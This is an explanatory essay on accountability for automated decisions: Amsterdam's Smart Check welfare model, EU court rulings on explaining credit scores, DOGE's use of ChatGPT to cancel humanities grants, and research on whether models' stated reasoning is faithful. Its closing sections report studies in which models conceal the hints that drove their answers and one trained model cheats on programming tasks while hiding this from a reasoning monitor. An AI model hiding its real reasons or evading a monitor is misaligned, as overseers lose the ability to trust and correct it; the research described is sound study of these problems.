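Amsterdam tested a readable model, Smart Check, in a trial that ended in 2023. It flagged new welfare applications for investigation. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which also uses many small trees but keeps the contribution of each input separate, so staff can see how much a person's assets or number of addresses added to the score. It had 15 inputs, and the city left out gender, nationality and age. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city released its documents as soon as the reporters asked.

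The city also ran the reporters' tests on its own computers and returned totals for each group. These included the number of people the model had wrongly flagged, which Rotterdam had withheld. Staff checked the first version's choices, with the following results.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
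| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth. As with COMPAS, a model generally cannot equalise all the measures, so a city has to choose which matters most. Amsterdam chose the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared.

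When Amsterdam used the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, it was biased in the opposite direction from before. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The city had built the model to reduce investigations, but it led to more of them and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the right cases. The city stopped the trial in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Screening went back to caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

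Smart Check's readable model made it easier to see how it reached a score, but nobody could have told from the model how its errors would be distributed among next summer's applicants. The city needed outcomes to find that out. The totals the city shared let the reporters measure errors by group, which they could not do in Rotterdam even though they had the whole model. But the reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

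*Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public Algorithm Register last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still makes the outdated claim that it is better at choosing which applications to investigate than staff are.

### Who should see the model

De Laat concludes that for now only oversight bodies should have full access to decision-making algorithms, under a duty of secrecy, while people affected by a decision should get an explanation of it. He starts from the position that everyone should have full access, then weighs three objections. Published datasets could leak personal details and end up with data brokers. People who know which facts count against them can hide those facts, as taxpayers could if they knew the rules for choosing audits. Companies also want to keep their models from competitors.

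Privacy is a strong reason to keep Rotterdam's training records closed, because 315 facts about a person could identify her even without a name. It is a weaker reason to hide the model, because outsiders could check it without real records. Braun and colleagues also made an artificial dataset that resembled the real one, and most of their tests gave similar results on it. Gaming the model is less of a worry here than in tax, since nobody can change their age to avoid an investigation, and the city wants people to improve their Dutch. Accenture's contract had ended in 2018, which weakens the case for commercial secrecy.

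Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle in the United States. Feathers reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained copies of government contracts that required the seller of Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection program, to test it. When the group asked for the test results, agencies resisted, in some cases saying the results were proprietary. A competitor could hardly copy a program from its error rates, so keeping them secret mostly protects the seller from embarrassment.

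Rotterdam and Amsterdam provide mixed evidence on leaving oversight to official bodies. In Rotterdam, auditors raised the main concerns about two years before the press did. In Amsterdam, the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients, called for an end to the experiment. Its members argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

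De Laat's restriction therefore makes sense for personal records but goes too far for results. A city could give auditors the full data and publish how often its model flags each group, and how often it does so wrongly, without identifying anyone or revealing how to avoid selection. Rotterdam already had code that could have produced some of these figures.

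## Credit scores and the right to an explanation in Europe

People in the European Union can use Article 15 of the GDPR to ask why a model scored them badly, which figures on how it treats whole groups do not explain. Article 15 entitles them to find out whether an organisation is using data about them, to get a copy of that data, and to learn whether the organisation has made an automated decision about them. If it has, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. Lawyers argued for years about how much that phrase required companies to reveal. It was also unclear which company had to answer when one calculated a score and another acted on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, settled much of this in two rulings about credit scores, in 2023 and 2025.

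### A refusal split between two companies

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts whether people will pay their debts. It groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to tell her which facts it had used or how much each had counted. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

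The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court noticed a gap in the law that could leave her without an explanation from either company. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the lender could not explain it because it had received the score without the calculation.

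The CJEU closed most of this gap by reading "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the credit score itself. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Article 22 also requires the decision to have significant effects, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that calculated it has made an automated decision and has the duty to explain it, which the agency is able to do.

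According to a document from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, this applies even if a person makes the final decision on the loan. On that reading, the credit agency still has its duties when a bank employee signs the refusal, if she nearly always follows the score. The agency may then have to answer for reviewers who work for the bank, whereas Uber had to defend the work of its own reviewers in court.

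A smaller gap remains for applicants to lenders that rely less on scores. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another has staff read the files and refuses 60. The agency has to explain the scores it sends to the first bank. At the second, the score may be only one factor among several. If so, the agency has made no decision in the legal sense, and the bank's own decision is not solely automated. The CJEU did not set a percentage above which a lender draws strongly on a score. Refused applicants cannot find out which kind of bank they dealt with, because only the bank knows how often its staff depart from the score. The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation that covers some decisions of this kind.

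The ruling also put SCHUFA's business in legal doubt, because Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) notes that the German court then had to examine whether German law provided an exception. The court had already expressed serious doubts, since the German statute regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

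SCHUFA told the judges that it had already erased OQ's disputed score. She had good reason to want this, but erasing a score can also destroy the evidence of how the agency reached it, so someone in her position would do better to get the explanation first.

### What counts as an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The country's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had given CK only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

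In October 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient, and its decision became final. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused because it judged that the company had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new since the decision.

CK sued again, and a court in Vienna appointed an expert. The court found clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's account was false. The information the company had sent CK suggested her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The expert thought she should get the formula, the value it assigned to each of her characteristics, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

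The CJEU held in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind an automated decision worked and why it produced its result. The company must describe, concisely and in terms that are easy to understand, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The right exists because people who don't know the reasons for a decision cannot usefully give their view of it or contest it.

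A complicated formula does not meet this standard on its own, because most people could not follow it. Neither does a detailed description of every step in the calculation, which would be too long. But a company cannot use the complexity of its model as an excuse for explaining nothing. A bare list of data would clearly fall short too, though the judgment does not discuss one. A woman who learns that an agency used her age, address and sex still does not know which of them counted against her, or how. Another part of Article 15 already entitles her to see the data so that she can correct mistakes.

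The judges ruled that the "mere communication" of a formula was not enough, which leaves room for a court to order a company to supply both the formula and a readable explanation. CK's expert had good reason to want both, because an outsider with the formula and the data could have checked whether the explanation was true. The ruling gave CK less than that, requiring Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the actual profile, if the Vienna court confirmed it, differed from the result it had sent her. She would have to trust the new explanation unless a court or regulator examined it.

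### Weighing trade secrets

According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, Dun & Bradstreet claimed secrecy for its calculation logic and exact data sources. An Austrian statute supported the company by generally ruling out access that would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit such a rule, because a national parliament may not settle every conflict between access and secrecy in advance.

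A company that claims a trade secret must instead show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, limited to what she needs to exercise her rights effectively, but it should not leave her with nothing. In a case like CK's, a court might read the formula and the other customers' scores itself, then tell her which of her characteristics had lowered her score and by how much.

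This resembles de Laat's proposal to reserve full access for oversight bodies. The compromise is sensible because regulators' staff are already bound to professional secrecy and have no use for a rival scoring formula. However, it usually depends on somebody complaining. The judgment does not set a procedure for a company that receives a request when no case is pending, so a company could refuse at first and wait to see whether the applicant persists. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the ruling in Luxembourg, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long.

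### Explaining a score by changing the facts

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept, for example, an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their example is a letter telling an applicant that she was denied a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and that she would have got it with £45,000. The applicant learns something she can act on, and the lender does not have to describe how its model works. Wachter and colleagues also wrote that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, a view that the 2025 ruling has superseded.

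An invented credit score shows how counterfactuals work:

score = 600 + 2 × months at current address − 40 × missed payments

The pass mark is 620. An applicant who has lived at her address for 20 months and missed one payment scores 600 (600 + 40 − 40), so the agency fails her. She would have passed if she had either missed no payments (640) or lived at her address for 30 months (620).

The table shows what three readers would learn if the agency disclosed the formula and pass mark, and what they would learn if it sent only a letter with the counterfactual about her address.

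| Reader | Formula and pass mark | "With 30 months at your address, you would have passed" |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Both ways to pass, and the fact that one missed payment cancels out 20 months, if she can do the arithmetic | One way to pass, and nothing about the missed payment |
| A regulator | The result for any applicant, and a way to test whether the rule disadvantages people who move often | A claim about one applicant, which it needs the formula to check |
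| A rival agency | The whole score, ready to copy | One point on the line between passing and failing |

The formula is more useful to this applicant because it is short. If the formula had hundreds of inputs, or were a model like Rotterdam's with 500 trees, it would be useless to her but still very valuable to the rival. The regulator needs the formula in either case, so a counterfactual can replace it only in the letter to the applicant.

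Counterfactuals can also reveal more when letters are combined. Another applicant, with two missed payments, would learn that he needed 50 months at his address (600 + 100 − 80 = 620). A rival who saw both letters, knew both payment histories and guessed that the score was a simple sum could work out that each missed payment adds 20 months to the time required. The rival would then know the agency's entire rule for passing, which is at least 10 months at an address plus 20 for each missed payment. A score with dozens of inputs would take many more letters to reconstruct, so companies with complicated models have less reason to refuse counterfactuals on grounds of secrecy.

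### The company picks the counterfactual

The applicant could do very different things with the two counterfactuals. If the agency tells her about the 30 months, she may wait another ten months and apply again. If it tells her about the missed payment, she may realise that she paid that bill and have the entry corrected. An agency that mentions only the address could hide its own mistake without saying anything false.

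Wachter and colleagues look for the counterfactual that changes the person's data as little as possible. A computer searches for an imaginary applicant, x′, who minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the imaginary applicant's score, y′ is the score she needs, and d is her distance from the real applicant, x. The program raises λ, the penalty for missing the target, until the score is close enough to y′. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each characteristic by that characteristic's spread among all applicants, then adding the results. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the applicants' distances from the characteristic's median value.

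Suppose the spread is 25 months for time at an address and 1 for missed payments. Ten more months at the address then count as a distance of 0.4 (10 ÷ 25), and removing the missed payment counts as 1, so the agency would write to the applicant about her address. If most applicants had spent similar lengths of time at their addresses and the spread were only 5 months, the ten months would count as 2, and the letter would be about the missed payment. The explanation changes because of other people's data, even though her own data and score stay the same.

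The effect also appears in tests by Wachter and colleagues on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. The network gave a below-average prediction for one Black student with a college grade average of 3.3 and an entrance exam score of 28. Under a crude measure of distance, the student would have needed to be white, with an exam score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, which American universities do not normally award, to get an average prediction. Under the measure based on typical spread, the student would have needed to be white and to score 33.5 on the exam, with the same grades.

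Both answers show that race affected the prediction. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority cited a similar case from Finland. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that a man asked why an automated system had refused him a loan, and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

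Race may have played a part even if a letter mentions only the exam score, because the letter describes only one way to a better result. In the law school test, none of the final counterfactuals for white students mentioned race, although the same model used it. Wachter and colleagues recommend using statistics on large numbers of decisions to find discrimination, and they suggest giving individuals several different counterfactuals. This would help the credit applicant if one of them concerned the missed payment.

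### An explanation can differ from the record

A counterfactual can also describe the wrong version of the model. Suppose the agency fails the applicant in March and raises the penalty for a missed payment from 40 points to 60 in May. When she asks for an explanation in June, an employee uses the current program and writes that she would have needed 40 months at her address (600 + 80 − 60 = 620), although 30 would have been enough in March. This does not explain the March decision, even though it is easy to understand and would probably satisfy her.

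The CJEU requires the company to explain what it "actually applied", which rules out such a letter. To comply, the agency needs the decision record from March. Anyone with access to the March version of the score could then rerun the decision with 30 months instead of 20 and confirm that the result changes. Without the record, neither the agency nor a court can tell a true counterfactual from a plausible one. The judgment does not specify which records a company must keep, but companies must be able to prove that they followed the GDPR, which gives regulators some basis for demanding records.

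### Later rulings and the Dutch draft

Courts have begun to apply the right. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court relied on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling in May 2025 when it gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. EU judges have also ruled that an organisation may refuse even a person's first access request as "excessive" in exceptional circumstances, according to Osborne Clarke's *Data law* (2026). This should rarely affect someone who only wants to know why a lender turned her down.

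The Dutch authority published draft guidance on explanations in April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. Under the draft, organisations must always provide a general description of how they make automated decisions, usually in advance. People can then request an explanation of their own case. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) lists what this explanation contains: the personal data used as factors, the weight of each factor in that decision, intermediate steps such as scores, and how the data led to the outcome. The authority recommends putting the most important points in a short overview and letting people click through to the rest.

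For the invented score, the agency would have to tell the applicant that her 20 months earned 40 points, her missed payment lost her 40, and her total was 600. She could work out the rest of the formula from that. The draft therefore calls for much more than a single counterfactual, and the agency could hardly comply without revealing how its score works. The agency may limit the explanation to protect a genuine trade secret or to stop people from manipulating the system, but a general worry about either is not enough. It would also have to tell her that it had withheld information and why, and that she could complain to the authority or go to court. This partly addresses the problem of companies that refuse and wait, since applicants would at least learn that there was something to challenge.

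The draft also calls for precise wording, citing an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too vague for an explanation. PPC Land describes two versions of a sample letter. The first attributes a high score to "FEAT_1_V.0.1", while the authority's improved version lists the size of the requested loan as the most significant factor. The new letter is much easier to read, but it does not state how much less the applicant should have asked for, which a counterfactual would.

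For complex models, the authority discusses both factor weights, including those that SHAP calculates, and counterfactuals. It warns that neither technique yet explains a decision completely enough, so organisations may have to add information. It knows of no adequate technique for the most opaque models, and it expects organisations to establish whether they will be able to explain such a model's decisions at all before they use it. This is the draft's most demanding provision, because a lender that followed it might have to give up a more accurate model. The authority planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a workshop on the draft.

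Article 15(1)(h) relies on Article 22 to identify automated decisions, so changes to Article 22 could weaken the right to an explanation even if Article 15 stays the same. The European Commission has proposed turning Article 22 into a list of permitted uses. This would also weaken the CJEU's reading of the article as a prohibition, on which the SCHUFA ruling partly rests. According to PPC Land, the Dutch government has objected that parts of the wider reform go beyond simplification and threaten core principles of data protection. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already moved towards permitting automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, Rijo notes, British law has generally allowed significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

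## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT, and whether a model's stated reasons can be trusted

European law requires an explanation to describe what a company actually applied to a person's data. In March 2025, two US government employees used ChatGPT to write a reason for each of hundreds of grants they later cancelled. Neither man knew how ChatGPT had arrived at the reasons.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museum work. The two men worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up to cut spending. In early April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million, and scholarly associations and authors sued. On 7 May 2026 a federal judge in New York found the cancellations unlawful and reconstructed how DOGE had chosen the grants (McMahon,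 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

### From a yes-or-no question to a cancelled grant

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff rated every grant since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March DOGE's Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government or of judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant summaries for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

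Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave it a summary of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, consisting of "Yes" or "No" and a brief explanation. The prompt also ruled out the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", according to ACLS (2026), a list of court exhibits from the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs. Fox did not define DEI, and he later conceded that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh read none of the grant applications.

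The words "at all" meant that even a slight connection was enough for a yes, and nearly every humanities project touches on some group's history or culture. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, and its stated reason was that the edition would help people understand Roman history. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts and for a history of how plastics companies influenced building codes.

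*DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an odd example, a grant to the High Point Museum in North Carolina to replace its ageing heating and cooling system. ChatGPT answered yes because a better system would help preserve the collections, "aligning with the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences". The answer is about 155 characters long, which also exceeds the limit in the prompt. Eleven of the summaries concerned heating and cooling equipment, and ChatGPT flagged only two. The reason it gave for High Point would apply to almost any museum that wants to protect its collections, so it cannot explain why most of the others got a "No".

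Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the lists to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the grants whose rationale showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an account outside NEH.

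The letters gave the grantees different reasons. One version claimed that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with its own terms, and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken the terms, and the letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The museum in High Point, which eventually recovered about 70% of its award, could not have learned from this letter that a remark about diverse audiences had contributed to the cancellation.

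### How many grants DOGE screened and cancelled

Published figures for the case differ, mostly because they count different things. These are the main ones in McMahon's opinion.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,295 | Grants from President Biden's term on a list that Cavanaugh sent to NEH on 12 March |
| 1,162 | Summaries that Fox put to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants that DOGE marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason |
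| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists for cancellation |
| More than 1,400 | Grants that DOGE cancelled |
| About 40 | Grants from Biden's term that DOGE spared |

Fox's spreadsheet contains 1,162 summaries, in rows 2 to 1,163. Rogelberg's figure of 1,163 probably includes the header row. She also reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of these grants and that DOGE kept 42, which leaves 64 of her total unaccounted for. The 42 are probably all the grants DOGE spared, not just the ones ChatGPT did not flag.

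ChatGPT may not have flagged all 1,057, although McMahon's wording suggests that it did. According to ACLS, Fox also marked as DEI every grant that NEH staff had considered at risk, without asking ChatGPT about each one, and the total may include some of those. Depending on the count, DOGE cancelled between about 340 and 420 grants that it had not marked as DEI. McMahon found that DOGE cancelled them because they dated from Biden's term.

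### How the process came to light

Nobody at DOGE had set out to keep a decision record. When the plaintiffs sued, the government gave the court 27 documents and presented them as the complete record. All of them came from NEH, and none mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon found that they did not show who had selected the grants or how. She ordered the government to supply the missing material and allowed the plaintiffs' lawyers to investigate. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and in January 2026 Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald answered questions under oath.

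McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations in 2025, but she thought then that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove DOGE had acted without legal authority. Because of the documents and testimony that came in later, they won on that claim too.

The reconstruction worked because different records covered different steps. Fox's spreadsheet kept each summary next to ChatGPT's answer. He had copied the answers unchanged, so lawyers could match them to the lists he sent McDonald. The emails showed the order of events and who made the final decision. Testimony added what nobody had written down, such as that the two men had not opened the applications. Much of this was luck, because if Fox had noted only the names of the grants to cancel, the lawyers would have had to look for his ChatGPT history, if it still existed.

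Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and the plaintiffs asked the court to penalise the government for the missing messages. McMahon refused. Fox had testified that the real work took place over email and government phones, the plaintiffs had won without the messages, and they had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep evidence out of court.

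The file also contains little to explain why some grants survived. McDonald did not know why DOGE had kept one for an online encyclopedia of Virginia while cancelling others that mentioned inclusiveness. Cancellations are the best documented decisions, much as the British caseworkers had to justify only their disagreements. To ask ChatGPT the same questions again, an expert would also need the model version and settings, as for any replay of a language model, and to know whether Fox began a new conversation for each grant.

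### Why the court attributed ChatGPT's answers to the government

The government argued that if grants were classified by viewpoint, ChatGPT did it. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and to lawyers who might blame software for invented cases in their briefs.

McMahon concluded that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in an official action, they become the government's own. Her reasoning does not depend on how ChatGPT works. DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt and decided that any relation to DEI would count. Fox then adopted the answers wholesale. He called them an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. In Amsterdam, Uber likewise could give no examples of a conversation with a driver that had changed the outcome.

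This is a sensible way to close the "responsibility gap" that early writers on AI feared, because a court can hold a model's user responsible without anyone having to understand the model. The name on a letter is a less reliable guide to who made a decision. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) still describes McDonald as having cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates, although McMahon found that DOGE had made the decisions and that McDonald's signature was a "fig leaf".

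The government admitted that NEH grants had ended because of their perceived relation to DEI. It also argued that an elected administration may set new priorities, reduce waste and decline to pay for speech it does not want to support. McMahon accepted that a new administration may prefer different projects in future, but Congress had told NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures and had given DOGE no power over grants. The government also maintained that DOGE had only advised McDonald, which his email of 1 April made very hard to believe.

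The government's best ground for appeal is probably jurisdiction. It argues that disputes over cancelled grants are contract cases, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025 the Supreme Court sided with the government, at least in part, in two emergency orders about other grants. McMahon held that this case was different because the NEH plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and did not ask her to order payment. A higher court could reasonably disagree, since the justices gave no majority reasoning in the later order.

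According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026), McMahon permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations. She noted that an order to pay might belong in the other court, so grantees may still have to bring another case to collect their money.

### What a one-line reason is worth

McMahon's ruling on free speech does not depend on ChatGPT's explanations, because DOGE cancelled grants it believed were related to DEI. She relied more on the explanations in her ruling on equal protection, which concerns discrimination by race, sex and similar traits. She wrote that in hundreds of cases the rationale made clear that ChatGPT had flagged a grant "solely because" it involved a protected trait.

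This finding is well supported for the government but doubtful for ChatGPT. Fox adopted ChatGPT's explanations and defended several of them under oath. When lawyers asked why a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in Louisiana in 1873, counted as DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race." But even when ChatGPT's explanation mentions race, something else in the summary or the prompt may have produced the "Yes".

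One reason to doubt the model's explanation is that it came after the answer. A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the text before it. Fox's prompt had the model begin with "Yes" or "No", so unless it first worked through the question in hidden text, the explanation came too late to influence the answer. Once the model had written "Yes", the most natural way to continue was to argue for yes, however weak the case.

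Comparing ChatGPT's answers gives better evidence than reading them one at a time. ChatGPT flagged a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but not a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas. McMahon took this as a sign that ethnicity had made the difference. It may well have, but the projects also differed in other ways. A better test would be to remove the words "Chinese American" from the summary, leave the rest unchanged and ask ChatGPT again several times.

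McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Someone could test part of this by submitting 200 summaries with and without the sentence "We are looking for grants to cancel". Suppose the sentence raised the number of "Yes" answers from 90 to 150, but no explanation mentioned it. The explanations for the 60 extra grants would all cite something else in the summaries, even though the added sentence had caused the change.

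### Planting a hint

Researchers use the same method to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, that is, whether it reflects what drove the answer. They plant something in the prompt that should not matter, then check whether the answer changes and whether the model's text mentions it. This differs from feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs. Most of this work concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A chain of thought can affect the answer because it comes first, but Fox's explanations probably could not.

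In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran early tests of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they put several worked examples before a multiple-choice question and ordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on the new question. Across 13 kinds of task, biases like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned the bias.

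Another of their tests is closer to the NEH case. Turpin and colleagues gave the models short, ambiguous stories about two people who differed in race, for example, and asked which of them had probably done something wrong. They then swapped the two people's behaviour. Sometimes a model picked the same person in both versions, with an explanation that cited different details each time. Each explanation looked reasonable on its own. These models are now obsolete, and companies have since trained models to reason at length before answering.

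Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two such reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another placed the answer in data attached to the question. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and counted how often its chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

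Models sometimes switch answers by chance, so the count needs a correction. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with four options each. After the researchers add a hint, the model switches to the hinted answer on 300 questions and to some other answer on 40. Those 40 switches are spread over two options, or about 20 each, so chance probably accounts for about 20 of the switches to the hinted answer as well. If the model mentions the hint in 70 cases, the corrected rate is 70 out of 280, or 25%, and not 70 out of 300. In general,

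corrected rate = F ÷ [1 − q ÷ ((n − 2) × p)]

Here F is the uncorrected rate, n is the number of options, p is the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer, and q is the share on which it switches to an answer that was not hinted.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. For a hint that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. An auditor who relied on the text would have missed the majority of these cases, which mattered most. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, which suggests that allowing more than 120 characters would not have solved Fox's problem.

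In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings its stated reasons included the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

A planted hint is artificial, but Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found similar problems without one. They asked models paired questions, such as whether one film came out before another and then whether the second came out before the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in this way on 13% of pairs, while the best reasoning models did so on well under 1%. Fox could have run a crude version of this check by also asking whether each grant was unrelated to DEI.

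### Why the text is still evidence

A model that fails to mention a hint may still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately. Most hints in these experiments, such as a professor's recommendation of one option, can be used without written reasoning. In a 2025 study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints that required real calculation, and the models nearly always wrote out how they were using them. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) similarly found that when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read it.

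This helps people supervising a model on long, difficult work more than it helps offices. A modern model can easily decide whether a three-sentence summary relates to DEI or whether an applicant's letter mentions a change of address. It can probably do so without writing anything down first, so its written reasons are least reliable for the short decisions that an office would most like to automate.

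Reading a model's reasoning also catches misconduct that would otherwise go unnoticed. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used one model to monitor another that was cheating on programming tasks, for example by making a program quit before the tests could run. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers trained the model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it eventually learned to keep cheating without writing about it. A company that wants honest reasoning must therefore be careful about rewarding reasoning that only looks good.

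Models have so far been bad at controlling their chains of thought on request. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) told models to reason in certain ways, such as without using a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed these instructions about 3% of the time, compared with about 62% for similar instructions about its final answer. A model that struggles to leave out a word when told to would probably also struggle to leave out a plan. But the experiment tested whether models could follow instructions, while Baker and colleagues' model learned to hide its cheating through training, without being told to.

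Detection rates from 2025 are a poor guide to newer models until someone repeats the tests. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its latest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and a company has little to gain from exaggerating such a problem.

A stated reason is most useful to an investigator when it counts against the system or its user. If a chain of thought mentions that an applicant's surname sounds foreign, the investigator has a strong lead and can change the surname to see whether the answer changes. A chain of thought that discusses only income is weak evidence that the surname played no part. Similarly, the explanations in Fox's spreadsheet that mentioned race or sex gave the plaintiffs' lawyers good questions to ask him, but an explanation that mentioned neither would not have cleared him.

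### What an action log adds

AI agents produce another kind of evidence. When an agent reads a file, the model writes a request, and separate software opens the file and returns its contents. That software can also log the request, the time and the result. The model does not write the log, so the log does not depend on the model's account of its own behaviour.

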